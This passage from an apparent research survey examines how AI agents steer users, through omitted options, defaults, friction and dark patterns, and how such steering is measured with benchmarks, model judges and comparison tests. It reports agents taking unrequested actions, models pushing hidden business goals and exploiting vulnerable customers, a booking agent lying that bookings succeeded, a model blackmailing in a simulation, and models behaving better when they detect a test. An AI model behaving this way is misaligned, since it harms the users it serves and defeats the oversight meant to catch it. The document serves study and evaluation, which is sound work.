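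Software has close equivalents. An assistant with no cancel function is like the low chair. A setting that only customer service can change is like the table, which stays in place until a carer moves it. A cancellation page four menus deep is more like the bell, because it exists but few people reach it.

### Skilled care or restraint?

A room can be arranged to help people move rather than restrain them, for example with handrails and raised chairs. In *Nudging in the nursing home*, Mortensen, Nåden and colleagues (2024) studied how staff in three Norwegian units used the surroundings and their own manner to guide residents. One researcher spent seven to eight weeks in each unit, and 20 staff members gave interviews. They counted an influence as a nudge if it came before the decision, benefited the person and was easy to resist.

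Many of the examples meet these criteria. Staff put out a wet cloth or a toothbrush to encourage residents to wash themselves. An occupational therapist found out in advance whether a resident preferred coffee or tea, then named the preferred drink last, which made the question easier to answer.

Other examples are less clear. One resident usually said she would brush her teeth later. A carer handed her the toothbrush before she could speak and said firmly, "This is important", and the resident brushed her teeth properly for the first time since the researcher arrived. Another carer had a patient who always refused a shower. One day the carer turned on the water without asking and began with the patient's feet. The patient said, "Oh, that's lovely", and let the carer continue little by little. It is hard to call this a nudge, because the carer had stopped asking in order to avoid hearing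 "no".

Mortensen and colleagues regard much of this as skilled care. Carers who kept asking about preferences took longer and sometimes exhausted the residents, while experienced carers asked less and had more time to talk about the resident's family. One resident preferred the experienced carers because the routine seemed to happen by itself. But the researchers also saw a risk. One carer said that coaxing sometimes bordered on manipulation, and staff who said they respected refusals later described overcoming a refusal as a success.

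One resident's comment is weak evidence of what residents want. The experienced carers also followed nearly the same routine with everybody, so they can't have relied mainly on knowing each person's wishes. Still, questions can wear people out, and this matters for AI because the obvious safeguard against an overbearing agent is to make it ask before it does anything.

### What an AI system can arrange

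The order of options is probably the weakest way to steer people's choices. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, people chose sponsored books hardly more often than chance when a search page listed those books first.

Leaving options out can influence a choice more than defaults or friction do. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) gives the example of tutoring software that lets a student ask for a hint or try another step, but doesn't mention asking a teacher, opening a textbook or taking a break. Students know they can ask a teacher, so this omission may do little harm, but someone choosing an insurance policy may not know which options are missing.

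Preselected choices can have large effects. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a study of American retirement plans in which automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees from 49 to 86 percent. An agent could preselect travel insurance or permission to store a user's documents. Retirement savers usually benefit from the default, but inertia would also keep users in a default that benefited only the company.

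Extra steps make refusing or leaving harder. The American privacy organisation EPIC (2026) found in *Good Luck Opting Out* that many major platforms use manipulative designs when people try to opt out of the sale and sharing of their personal data. Privacy laws in 21 US states give people a right to opt out, so these designs make an existing right harder to use.

Repeated requests for permission exploit the fact that a "yes" usually lasts longer than a "no". Suppose a user doesn't want to share their contacts, but has a 5 percent chance of accepting each request by mistake or out of impatience. If the requests are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of twenty is

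1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Each request is easy to refuse, yet the system will probably get the permission. Remembering the first refusal would prevent this.

Finally, an agent can act before the user has decided, as the carer did with the shower.

### Why agents have more of these means

When a chatbot recommends a flight, the traveller still has to visit a website and will probably see other flights there. An agent may search, compare, fill in the form and pay, and show the traveller only the result, so it can omit options or accept defaults without the traveller noticing. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that being able to decide whether to use an AI's output doesn't by itself give a person control over the action the AI carries out. For example, a traveller who approves "the 9:30 flight" may also be approving a fare without luggage.

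*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) examines what agents do without permission on harmless programming tasks. Users rarely list everything an agent must leave alone, so the agent has to infer the limits of the task. The researchers ran the benchmark's 500 scenarios about 7,500 times in total across four agent products. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0 percent of runs when the prompt stated the limits, and in 17.1 percent when it didn't. The second figure is probably closer to ordinary use. Agents that asked before continuing also did better than those with more freedom.

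An unrequested action doesn't always steer the user. An agent that tidies up an extra file may just have misjudged the task. An unrequested action becomes a restraint when undoing it is harder than accepting it. The criteria in the scoring guide of *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) include how easily the user could reverse the action, whether the agent sought permission, and whether it told the user what it had done. Disclosing a way to undo the action counts in the agent's favour only if the action is reversible. The guide also doesn't penalise extra work that the user approves during the session. This is reasonable when the user approves before the agent acts, but afterwards a user may say "fine" because objecting would take more effort.

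Agents acting for a user also encounter defaults and nudges set by other companies. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) altered real shopping pages before agents saw them, and found that prices, ratings, product order and nudges affected agents' choices significantly more than people's. More reasoning may help only partly. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), agents set to reason more were much less likely to follow a default but more susceptible to social influence. A user may therefore end up with a shop's default even if the agent's operator had no stake in it.

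### Five flights, two on the screen

Suppose an agent finds five flights to Lisbon and shows a traveller two of them. The table uses invented figures and adds to each fare the amount the traveller would pay to avoid that flight's inconveniences, such as an early start or a change of planes.

| Departure | Fare | Inconvenience | Total cost | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:10, direct | £80 | £20 | £100 | No |
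| 09:30, direct | £120 | £0 | £120 | Yes |
| 13:00, one change | £95 | £40 | £135 | No |
| 17:40, direct | £140 | £0 | £140 | Yes |
| 21:15, direct | £70 | £45 | £115 | No |

The traveller sensibly picks the 09:30 flight, but the 06:10 would have suited them better, so its omission leaves them £20 worse off. A second traveller would pay £50 to avoid an early start and £60 to avoid a late arrival. For them, the 09:30 is the best of all five flights. The same shortlist saves this traveller time without leaving them worse off, even though the two transcripts could be identical.

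The agent could largely solve the problem by adding, "I left out three cheaper flights that leave early, arrive late or involve a change." The first traveller could then ask for the early one. If a traveller asked for cheaper flights and the agent showed the same two again, it would be overriding an expressed wish, which is much closer to grey-zone restraint.

Suppose the agent has already bought the 09:30 ticket, and cancelling costs £30. The first traveller then discovers the 06:10 flight, but switching would bring its total cost to £130, against £120 for keeping the ticket, so it is now rational to stay with the worse flight. The agent has changed what the choice costs, though it hasn't misled or pressed the traveller at this point.

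*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of agents that exceed their permission, counts unauthorised purchases like this one as financial loss. Its runs last at most five minutes, so it could miss an agent that gradually takes over a user's bookings over months.

### Dark patterns in chatbots

Designers call interface choices that deceive or manipulate users "dark patterns". In May 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy organisation in Washington, published *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a taxonomy of 37 such patterns. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) collected patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other technologies, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. The taxonomy is therefore a better guide to which patterns are possible than to how common they are. Some patterns, such as charging users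 to avoid losing features they already have, had not yet turned up in chatbots.

The table places CDT's five groups in the care scheme. The matches are inferences, and most groups contain several care forms.

| CDT group | Examples | Nearest care forms |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Saving chats by default; making accounts hard to delete; promising to keep a secret | Grey-zone restraint; white lies |
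| Informationally misleading design | Claiming to care about the user; preselecting consent to training on chats | White lies; grey-zone restraint |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | Ending replies with teasers; rewarding daily visits | Diversion; offers |
| False social and emotional connection | Making users feel guilty for leaving | Interpersonal pressure; white lies |
| Incentivised and coercive monetisation | Pushing upgrades; confusing price tiers; threatening to delete stored memories | Pressure; grey-zone restraint; threats |

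CDT sorted the patterns by kind of risk, so grey-zone restraint is scattered across the groups. For example, preselected settings come under misleading information, although a pre-ticked box may not misinform anyone. A company using the taxonomy to check its product could fix the false statements in that group and overlook the settings.

ChatGPT's reminder to take a break is a good example of friction. In the version CDT reproduces, "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while the option to leave is small text reading "This was helpful". Users can still leave, and the reminder may do some good, but the design encourages them to stay.

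Some of CDT's other examples are less convincing. When a user wanted furniture advice, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the dimensions of the room, which CDT presents as a way of extracting personal data. CDT acknowledges that such questions can be helpful, and it seems hard to give useful furniture advice without them. In another case, a researcher turned off ChatGPT's data consent option and lost two years of work. CDT classifies this as coercion, but if the researcher didn't know they would lose the work, the penalty can't have put pressure on their decision, however harmful it was.

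### Measuring support for user choice

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 language models support people's ability to shape their own future. It covers six behaviours, with 500 simulated requests for each. OpenAI's o3 judges the replies, starting each at ten points and deducting points for specified faults. The final score is the average, converted to a percentage.

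Three of the behaviours relate directly to defaults and missing options. One is asking for crucial information that a request lacks instead of guessing it. Models scored 24.2 percent on this behaviour on average. Twelve older models scored under 10 percent, while four of the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62.2 and 81.4 percent, so the average is a poor guide to current models.

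In the second, a user asks the model to make an important decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. The average was 39.2 percent, ranging from 59.5 percent for Anthropic's models to 17.8 percent for xAI's. Models typically expressed hesitation, then recommended a course of action anyway.

The third test gives the user an odd priority, such as a liking for palindromes, that conflicts with a conventional benefit such as money. A model loses points for steering the user towards the money. Models averaged 42.1 percent, and Anthropic's did worst, at 25.1 percent. An agent with the same tendency might leave out the flight a traveller wanted because most people would prefer a cheaper one.

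Judging these behaviours is partly a matter of opinion. When 468 people rated a sample of replies, the judge's agreement with their average was 0.583, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Individual raters agreed less with the average of the others (0.320). Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets, and note that experienced users may prefer getting a quick answer over being asked a question. The tests cover only single replies, so they can't detect an exit that is hard to find or a request repeated every week.

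*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) comes closer to grey-zone restraint. It tests personal agents acting for a user through a platform with its own aims. The 17 open-weight models tested (models anyone can download) had more trouble with the platform's data requests and the user's consent rules than with ranking options. A simple rule-based agent did better than the models, and neither a checklist nor a firewall closed more than a small part of the gap. The most faithful models were also the least intrusive, which suggests that an agent can respect its user's choices without constantly interrupting. However, the users and platforms were synthetic, so the study did not measure how real people felt about the interruptions.

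*ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes further measures, including whether alternatives are available, whether the agent accepts a refusal, and whether the user can undo the agent's actions. Testers could also measure friction by comparing the number of steps needed to accept and to refuse. If accepting an upgrade takes one click and declining it takes six, the design favours accepting, whatever the agent says.

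### Defaults fitted to each person

Nudging is usually defended on the grounds that some arrangement is unavoidable and people can still choose differently. This defence extends to software, and Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024) accept in *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents* that surroundings free of nudges might not exist. The defence works well for a pension scheme with a simple opt-out form, but it doesn't cover the flights, because a traveller can't choose one the agent has hidden.

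Adaptive systems weaken the claim that people can still choose differently. Nallur and colleagues describe "hypernudges", which are nudges that software fits to the individual. A phone can record what its owner reads, buys and types, and match the owner with similar people. A learning algorithm then tries different nudges at different times of day and keeps those that work. Ordinary nudges affect only some people because not everyone has the same biases. Suppose three defaults each sway a different 30 percent of users. A company that must pick one sways 30 percent, but a system that learns which default works on whom could sway 90 percent. Each default would still look easy to resist in a test on the whole population, because 70 percent of people resist it.

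Nallur and colleagues also argue that users can't withdraw consent when an agent adapts its nudges by itself. This seems too strong, since a company could let users switch the adaptation off, though they would have to know about it to look for that option. They ask designers to show that a nudge measurably benefits the user, to let the user refuse without penalty, to avoid unfair results and to make the nudge visible. They cite research in which visible nudges worked as well as hidden ones. Designers therefore have little excuse for hiding a nudge, but showing it may not protect the user much.

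Fitting a default to a person can also be considerate, as when the occupational therapist found out who liked tea and made that preference easier for the resident to express. A shopping agent that learned when its user was too tired to compare prices would instead be using personal knowledge to get a sale. Even well-meant personalisation can narrow what people choose. A resident who always gets tea because she once preferred it may never hear that there is also hot chocolate. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), delegating choices to AI agents made people's choices less distinctive and less varied. Personalised agents made choices more distinctive than generic agents did, but also less varied.

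## Detecting steering in model outputs

Measuring how often an agent makes users feel guilty or changes the subject requires reading its messages. A popular assistant writes far more than people can read, so researchers usually have people label a few hundred messages and a language model, called the model judge, label the rest. Both people and the model judge mislabel some messages, and the reported rate depends on how the researchers handle these errors.

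### From transcripts to a rate

Researchers have to decide what to count before they draw a sample. Most messages give an agent no reason to steer the user, so an agent that steers in 9 percent of messages may behave very differently from one that steers in 9 percent of cancellation requests. For a photo-storage company's agent, a sensible unit is the exchange in which a customer asks to cancel. A random sample of these exchanges is enough to estimate the rate of steering, but if one form of steering is rare, the sample may contain too few cases to test the judge. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, a study of customer-service assistants, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore had two people label 100 replies drawn at random and 200 from sets that contained more of the target behaviour.

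At least two people should label the same messages separately, following written coding rules. The share of labels on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose two raters each mark 5 of 100 messages as threats but never mark the same one. They still agree on the other 90 messages. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from two people who label at random but use each label as often as the raters did. In the example, pₒ is 0.90 and pₑ is 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses a similar scale and works for more than two raters.

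Raters agree more about what a message promotes than about whether it does so unfairly. Jiang and colleagues' two raters had a kappa of 0.90 on whether a reply steered the customer towards a particular option, but 0.69 on whether it exploited something the customer had disclosed. The three raters in *Agentic Relationship Harm* had an alpha of 0.90 on whether a model had refused a request, but only 0.49 on whether it had helped someone manipulate another person.

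When raters disagree about a message, it is better to settle the disagreement through discussion or a third rater than to drop the message from the test. *CLAIM* (2025), a system for finding manipulation in courtroom dialogues, tried to keep only dialogues with a majority verdict. Jiang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 or 0.89 between their judges' agreed labels and the human ones, but they calculated it only on the 252 replies where the two human raters had agreed. The other 48 were presumably harder, and a judge has to label messages like those too.

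The researchers then turn the coding rules into instructions for the judge. They should refine the instructions on one set of labelled messages and test the judge on another, because the instructions may fit quirks of the first set. The test measures sensitivity, which is the share of real cases the judge flags, and specificity, which is the share of harmless messages it does not flag.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

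The rate a judge reports consists of real cases it caught and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends. Epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

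true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. If it flags 9 percent of messages, the true rate is (0.09 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, or 5.3 percent. If it flags 30 percent, the true rate is 33.3 percent. The table gives rounded counts for 1,000 messages.

| | Judge flags 9% | Judge flags 30% |
|---|---|---|
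| Flagged messages | 90 | 300 |
| Real cases among them | 43 | 267 |
| False alarms | 47 | 33 |
| Real cases missed | 11 | 67 |
| Corrected rate | 5.3% | 33.3% |

At the lower rate, fewer than half the flagged messages are real cases. Someone who read a few of them might conclude that the judge was useless, even though it found four fifths of the manipulation. For this judge, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 20 percent and too low when it is above, so uncorrected rates make good and bad models look more alike than they are. In this example, one model appears to manipulate about three times as often as the other, but the corrected figure is about six times.

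The correction also adds uncertainty, because the researchers estimated sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. If they tested the judge on 100 real cases and 100 harmless messages, the 95 percent interval around 5.3 percent would run from zero to about 11 percent. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so labelling more harmless messages would narrow the interval most. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set first to learn which kind of message needs more labels.

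A judge with this specificity would flag 5 percent of messages even if the agent never manipulated anyone. If it flags fewer than that, the formula gives a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the same correction to study scientific reviews, set negative estimates to zero. This is reasonable, but a reported zero may mean only that the judge could not distinguish a low rate of manipulation from none.

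Low sensitivity is more dangerous because it can hide a system's faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault in agents that handle transactions. In one set of conversations, it flagged nothing. No formula can recover the true fault rate from that result, because a judge that always misses a kind of fault will report zero cases however common that fault is.

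Testing a judge once and applying the same correction to every model can distort comparisons, because the judge may be better at recognising one model's style than another's. Suppose two models both make users feel guilty in 20 percent of replies. The judge catches 90 percent of the first model's blunt attempts and 50 percent of the second's subtler ones. If researchers assume a sensitivity of 0.80 for both, the corrected rates are 22.7 and 12 percent, and the second model wrongly appears much safer.

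Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this in judges that marked answers to biology questions. A shared correction confidently favoured the less accurate model. Fiedler recommends labelling some replies from each model and checking sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each. This quantity is the denominator of the correction, so when it is small, small errors in the labels greatly change the result.

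### DarkBench

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test for manipulative design in chatbots. It tested 14 models with 660 prompts intended to bring out six behaviours, and three of those models also judged the replies. The behaviours were sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, favouring the developer's own products, "user retention" (trying to become the user's friend) and "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text the user had asked the model to summarise or rephrase).

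The headline figure, that these behaviours appeared in 48 percent of conversations, comes from GPT-4o's labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels for the same replies put the rate at 43 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's put it at 32 percent. The labels differed most for the behaviours closest to soft coercion. GPT-4o labelled user retention in 77 percent of the relevant conversations and Claude in 49 percent. The ranking of models was more stable, with Anthropic's models having the lowest rates in all three sets of labels, so the comparisons between companies seem more trustworthy than the percentages.

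Three people also labelled 1,680 examples. The judges agreed with them almost perfectly about harmful content but much less about sneaking, where kappa ranged from 0.42 to 0.56. For sycophancy, Gemini gave the same label as people 89 percent of the time, but its kappa was only 0.27. Sycophancy was rare, so a judge could match people's labels most of the time by hardly ever reporting it.

The prompts invite the behaviour they test for. In one, a user who has had a rough day and has nobody to talk to asks the chatbot to be a friend. A warm reply counts towards user retention, even though it may be what the user needs and doesn't necessarily overcome any reluctance. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they used adversarial prompts, so their figures don't estimate how often ordinary users meet these behaviours. They also couldn't test the hidden instructions that companies add to their products,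 and they collected only one reply to each prompt. *CogManip* similarly objects that static benchmarks differ considerably from real conversations.

DarkBench covers little of the care scheme. Kran and colleagues left out preselected options, obstacles to cancelling a service, and attempts to shame users into accepting, partly because they considered these to be features of an interface rather than a model. That was reasonable for a test of chatbots, but an agent that handles cancellations can use all three.

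All 14 models are now more than two years old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. Later work has moved towards longer conversations. For example, *AI Watchdog* describes ImpactBench, which uses simulated adversarial conversations to assess outcomes for people as well as the model's words.

### Datasets and classifiers

Researchers can also train a classifier, a smaller model that learns from examples how to label messages, but suitable examples are hard to find. Shen and colleagues' paper on hidden incentives lists datasets drawn from film dialogue (MentalManip), 1,063 courtroom transcripts (*CLAIM*) and 220 conversations from reality television. A classifier trained on film dialogue may recognise a shouted threat but miss an assistant that politely mentions a discount for the third time. ChatbotManip is more relevant because it contains 553 conversations in which one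 language model manipulates another that plays the user.

Shen and colleagues applied the judging instructions from four earlier projects to their own 1,035 conversations between people and chatbots. The labels for manipulation had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The labels therefore can't be used to measure effect, though they may still be correct, because a manipulative message can fail to change someone's beliefs.

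Classifiers do better when their training examples resemble the messages they will classify. Jiang and colleagues trained several on customer-service replies to distinguish sales pressure that exploited what a customer had disclosed about their situation from ordinary sales talk. The best classifiers were right 79 percent of the time when given only the reply and 83 percent when also given the customer's message. Language models given instructions but no such training were right at most 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even a capable model is therefore likely to make many errors if it is used to judge this distinction without training.

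The customer's message matters because the same words can be fair to one person and exploitative to another. "This option will take the pressure off" means something different to a customer who has just mentioned being too anxious to think. The classifiers also missed a larger share of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, between 15 and 29 percent, compared with 8 to 16 percent for matched customers who were not vulnerable. This may be because replies that comfort a worried customer use many of the same words as replies that exploit the worry.

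*Agentic Relationship Harm* tests a different risk: whether an agent will help its user manipulate someone else. In half of its 110 prompts, the user wants help with something like keeping another person emotionally dependent, and in the rest, the user wants help recognising or resisting such treatment. A local agent built on Llama 3.2 gave harmful help in 69 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second. Telling it to be safe reduced the first figure only to 60 percent.

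The researchers then added a filter that blocked any reply the judge had scored as clearly harmful. The judge found no harmful replies afterwards, but this was almost bound to happen because the filter used its scores. A second judge also found none, which is better evidence. A version of the filter without information about which group a prompt belonged to wrongly blocked one reply to a user who asked whether a chat partner was being manipulative. The reply had explained the partner's tactics, and the judge labelled the explanation as a use of those tactics. A steering detector could make the same mistake with an assistant that warns its user about a false countdown.

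An agent that passes this benchmark may still steer its own user. For example, it may refuse to write a guilt-inducing message to somebody's former partner but write one to its user when they cancel a subscription.

### Warning people during the conversation

Detection could also help users directly if an interface showed them the steering while they could still respond. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built such an interface and tested it with 488 people. Each participant asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as encouraging risky investments. After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants received a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels under replies that used a manipulative tactic, and could click a label to see the relevant words and an explanation.

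On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, or 78 percent less. Even with the labels in front of them, people accused the chatbot of manipulating them in fewer than 5 percent of their messages, whereas they disputed what it said in 28 percent.

The labels came from the chatbot itself. The researchers had instructed it to choose a tactic before it wrote each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. They had first tried a classifier, but it hardly agreed with the two researchers who labelled 100 replies (kappas of 0.01 to 0.11), and those two agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49). The experiment therefore shows how much accurate warnings might help, but nobody yet has a detector good enough to provide them.

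Every participant talked with a manipulative chatbot, so the study also couldn't test what happens when a warning is wrong. A notice that the chatbot might be manipulative could make people resist good advice too. The notice and the labels always appeared together, so the notice alone may have caused most of the effect. That would help designers, since a general warning needs no detector, but people might soon learn to ignore a warning shown in every conversation.

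### The comparison test

If an agent finds five flights and shows a traveller two, the transcript contains no sign of the other three, so even a better judge couldn't detect the omission. The transcript also lacks the evidence needed to tell whether an agent is steering the user through the order of options or through some kinds of distraction. For example, an agent that mentions a new feature during a cancellation may be following a sales instruction or may have brought it up without one.

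Researchers can detect this kind of steering by running the same request with and without a motive to steer. They might tell the agent in one version that the company earns commission on option A, and leave everything else the same. If the agent recommends A in 62 of 100 runs with the commission and 41 of 100 without it, the difference is 0.21. The 95 percent interval is

0.21 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 100)

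or about 0.07 to 0.35. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the effect could be small or very large. It also matters what the runs consist of. A hundred runs of one request show how the agent handles that request, while a hundred different requests say more about its general behaviour.

Researchers can measure more than which option the agent recommends. To detect omission, they can count how often each option appears in the reply. To detect steering through ordering, they can shuffle the list the agent receives and record each option's position in the reply. To detect distraction, they can count how often the agent answers the question it was asked. Raters don't have to decide whether a sentence is manipulative for any of these measures, which avoids most of the disagreement between them.

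The test measures only how much the commission changes the agent's recommendations. If the agent recommends A too often even without a commission, perhaps because A's maker wrote much of the text it was trained on, the test won't detect that bias. An agent without a commission is convenient as a baseline but may not be neutral. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar problem for measuring harm, where it is often unclear what to compare a system with.

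Jiang and colleagues used this method on a large scale. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each and asked each model 20 times which option it preferred. They kept a decision for a model only if at least 80 percent of its clear answers agreed. Then they gave the model the *other* option as a hidden business goal. A switch is easier to interpret in this design because the model has departed from its own settled advice.

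In the opening example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. When given no goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the goal they were given. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in at most about 2 percent of replies. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that promoted the goal rose from 14 percent when the models were given no goal to 54 percent when they were given one. It reached 69 percent when the instructions also promised the model points for success and told it to consider what the customer feared.

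To find out whether the models targeted vulnerable customers, the researchers compared customers who differed in one sentence. One said that money was tight and the other that it was no problem. The measure was how much more the goal increased exploitation for the first customer than for the second:

targeting = (E₁ − E₀) for the vulnerable customer − (E₁ − E₀) for the matched customer

E₁ is the share of replies that use the customer's situation as leverage with the goal, and E₀ is the share without it. If the goal raises this share from 5 to 30 percent for customers short of money and from 4 to 20 percent for the others, the targeting effect is 25 − 16, or 9 percentage points. The actual effect in the open models was 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 for anxious ones. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they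 knew a lot.

When told to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, the open models promoted it in only 26 percent of replies. They stopped targeting anxious customers but still targeted customers short of money almost as much as before. These replies were much harder to trace to the company. Detectors trained on overt sales talk did little better than chance at telling whether a covert push came from a hidden goal or from the model's own preference. Two people who tried the same task on 50 replies were right 56 and 66 percent of the time. Training the detectors on several styles of hiding helped a lot, but an auditor can't know in advance which style a company will use.

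An outsider usually can't run the comparison test because only the company can switch its instructions on and off. But outsiders can send a live assistant two requests that differ in one sentence about the customer. A difference in the replies shows where to look for exploitation but doesn't prove it, since an assistant should recommend a refund more strongly to someone who needs the money. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that platforms require businesses to register the commercial goals they give their assistants, so that auditors wouldn't have to infer them.

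### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Companies can train models on feedback from users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might learn from this by training small open models with simulated users, some of whom gave good ratings to harmful replies. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do things such as return to drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage the users who would rate it highly for doing so.

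The model still learned this when only 2 percent of users were susceptible. It identified them from cues in their background and gave the other 98 percent appropriate advice. The researchers had made the susceptible users easy to identify by describing them as gullible or dependent on the therapist, but report that the result did not require such an explicit description.

An average across all users almost completely hides manipulation that affects only a few of them. Suppose a chatbot manipulates 2 percent of its users in nine out of ten replies and never manipulates the rest, so that 1.8 percent of all replies are manipulative. The judge from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, would flag 6.4 percent of replies, compared with 5 percent for a chatbot that manipulated nobody. A random sample of 200 users would include only about four of those at risk.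 Researchers need to choose in advance which groups might be susceptible, sample enough people from each, and report each group's rate separately.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. The chatbot trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored the same on sycophancy and toxicity tests as it had before training. Adding ordinary safety training improved some scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, so the company could have wrongly concluded that the chatbot was much safer.

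Another attempted remedy changed the form of the steering. In a booking task, the agent's booking tool failed and users gave bad ratings when told, so the agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a model judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data, the agent stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In care terms, it had replaced white lies with something closer to diversion. The judge was worse at recognising this, and a company that measured only false statements would have recorded an improvement.

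The researchers also read the reasoning that the models wrote before replying to users. In it, the models nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A monitor that searched this reasoning for bad intentions would have found mostly kind ones, whether or not the reasoning reflects what drives the models.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The study shows that such targeting can develop, but not whether it has developed in any product. Later work by Jiang and colleagues reports that models can target people without being trained to, if a business gives them a goal and the customer mentions a weakness. This route is simpler, and an investigator could find the business's written instruction.

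### Models that notice a test

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. In Anthropic's blackmail simulation, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive much less often when it concluded that it was being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

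The measured rate of steering can be badly distorted if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model pressures 20 percent of customers when it doesn't detect a test and 2 percent when it does. If it detects four tests in five, researchers will measure a rate of 5.6 percent. Correcting for the judge's errors doesn't help, because the judge has correctly labelled an unrepresentative set of replies.

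The comparison test can understate steering. A request with a secret sales goal looks more like a test than the same request without one, so a model might detect the test only in the version with the goal and steer less there. GPT-6.1 Sol's very low rate in Jiang and colleagues' study could reflect better training, recognition of an artificial scenario, or both. Their experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

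Researchers can make tests less obvious by replaying real conversations, with the users' permission, up to the point where the user refuses. They can also report results separately for runs in which the model mentions a test, although a model may suspect one without mentioning it. The most direct check is for the company to apply the same judge to a sample of ordinary conversations after release. If the agent pressures far more customers in those conversations than it did in the tests, the tests were unrepresentative, whatever the reason.

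### Which method detects which form

The table compares these three methods across the forms of coercion drawn from care research, with argument and emotional pressure in separate rows. "Records" means information the company has and the user doesn't, including logs, prices, contracts and the agent's instructions. The entries are inferences from how each method works, since nobody has yet tested all three on every form.

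| Form | Reading one transcript | Checking records | Comparing runs with and without a motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion of attention | Shows an unanswered request but not the reason | May reveal an instruction to change the subject | Detects it, by counting unanswered requests |
| White lie | Detects it only if the transcript contradicts the claim | Detects it | Shows whether the motive makes false claims more common |
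| Argument | Detects the reasons given but not those left out | Shows whether the reasons are true | Detects one-sided selection |
| Interpersonal pressure | Detects it, though raters often disagree | Adds little | Shows whether the motive causes it |
| Offer | Detects it if the agent states the condition | Shows whether the user was already entitled to the benefit | Shows whether the motive brings it out |
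| Threat | Detects it if the agent states the penalty | Distinguishes a threat from an honest warning or a bluff | Shows whether the motive brings it out |
| Grey-zone restraint | Usually misses it | Detects missing tools, preselected options and extra steps | Detects omitted or reordered options, but not a missing tool that both versions lack |

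## Testing whether steering changes what people think and do

A mild message can influence people more than an openly manipulative one. In the farewell experiment with the companion Jessie, a promise of "one more thing" held people far longer than pleading did. Labelling an assistant's messages therefore measures only its propensity, or how often it produces manipulative cues such as appeals to guilt. To measure its efficacy, or how far it changes what people believe or do, researchers have to compare people who used it with people who used something else.

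Each measurement corresponds to a kind of harm. Process harm is bypassing someone's reasoning, whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs if the person ends up with a worse belief or decision. If an assistant falsely says the cancellation page is down, it does process harm even to a customer who checks and cancels anyway. It does outcome harm only if the customer pays for another month. Researchers can't ethically cause serious losses, so their experiments use small or imaginary losses as a proxy for outcome harm.

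### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

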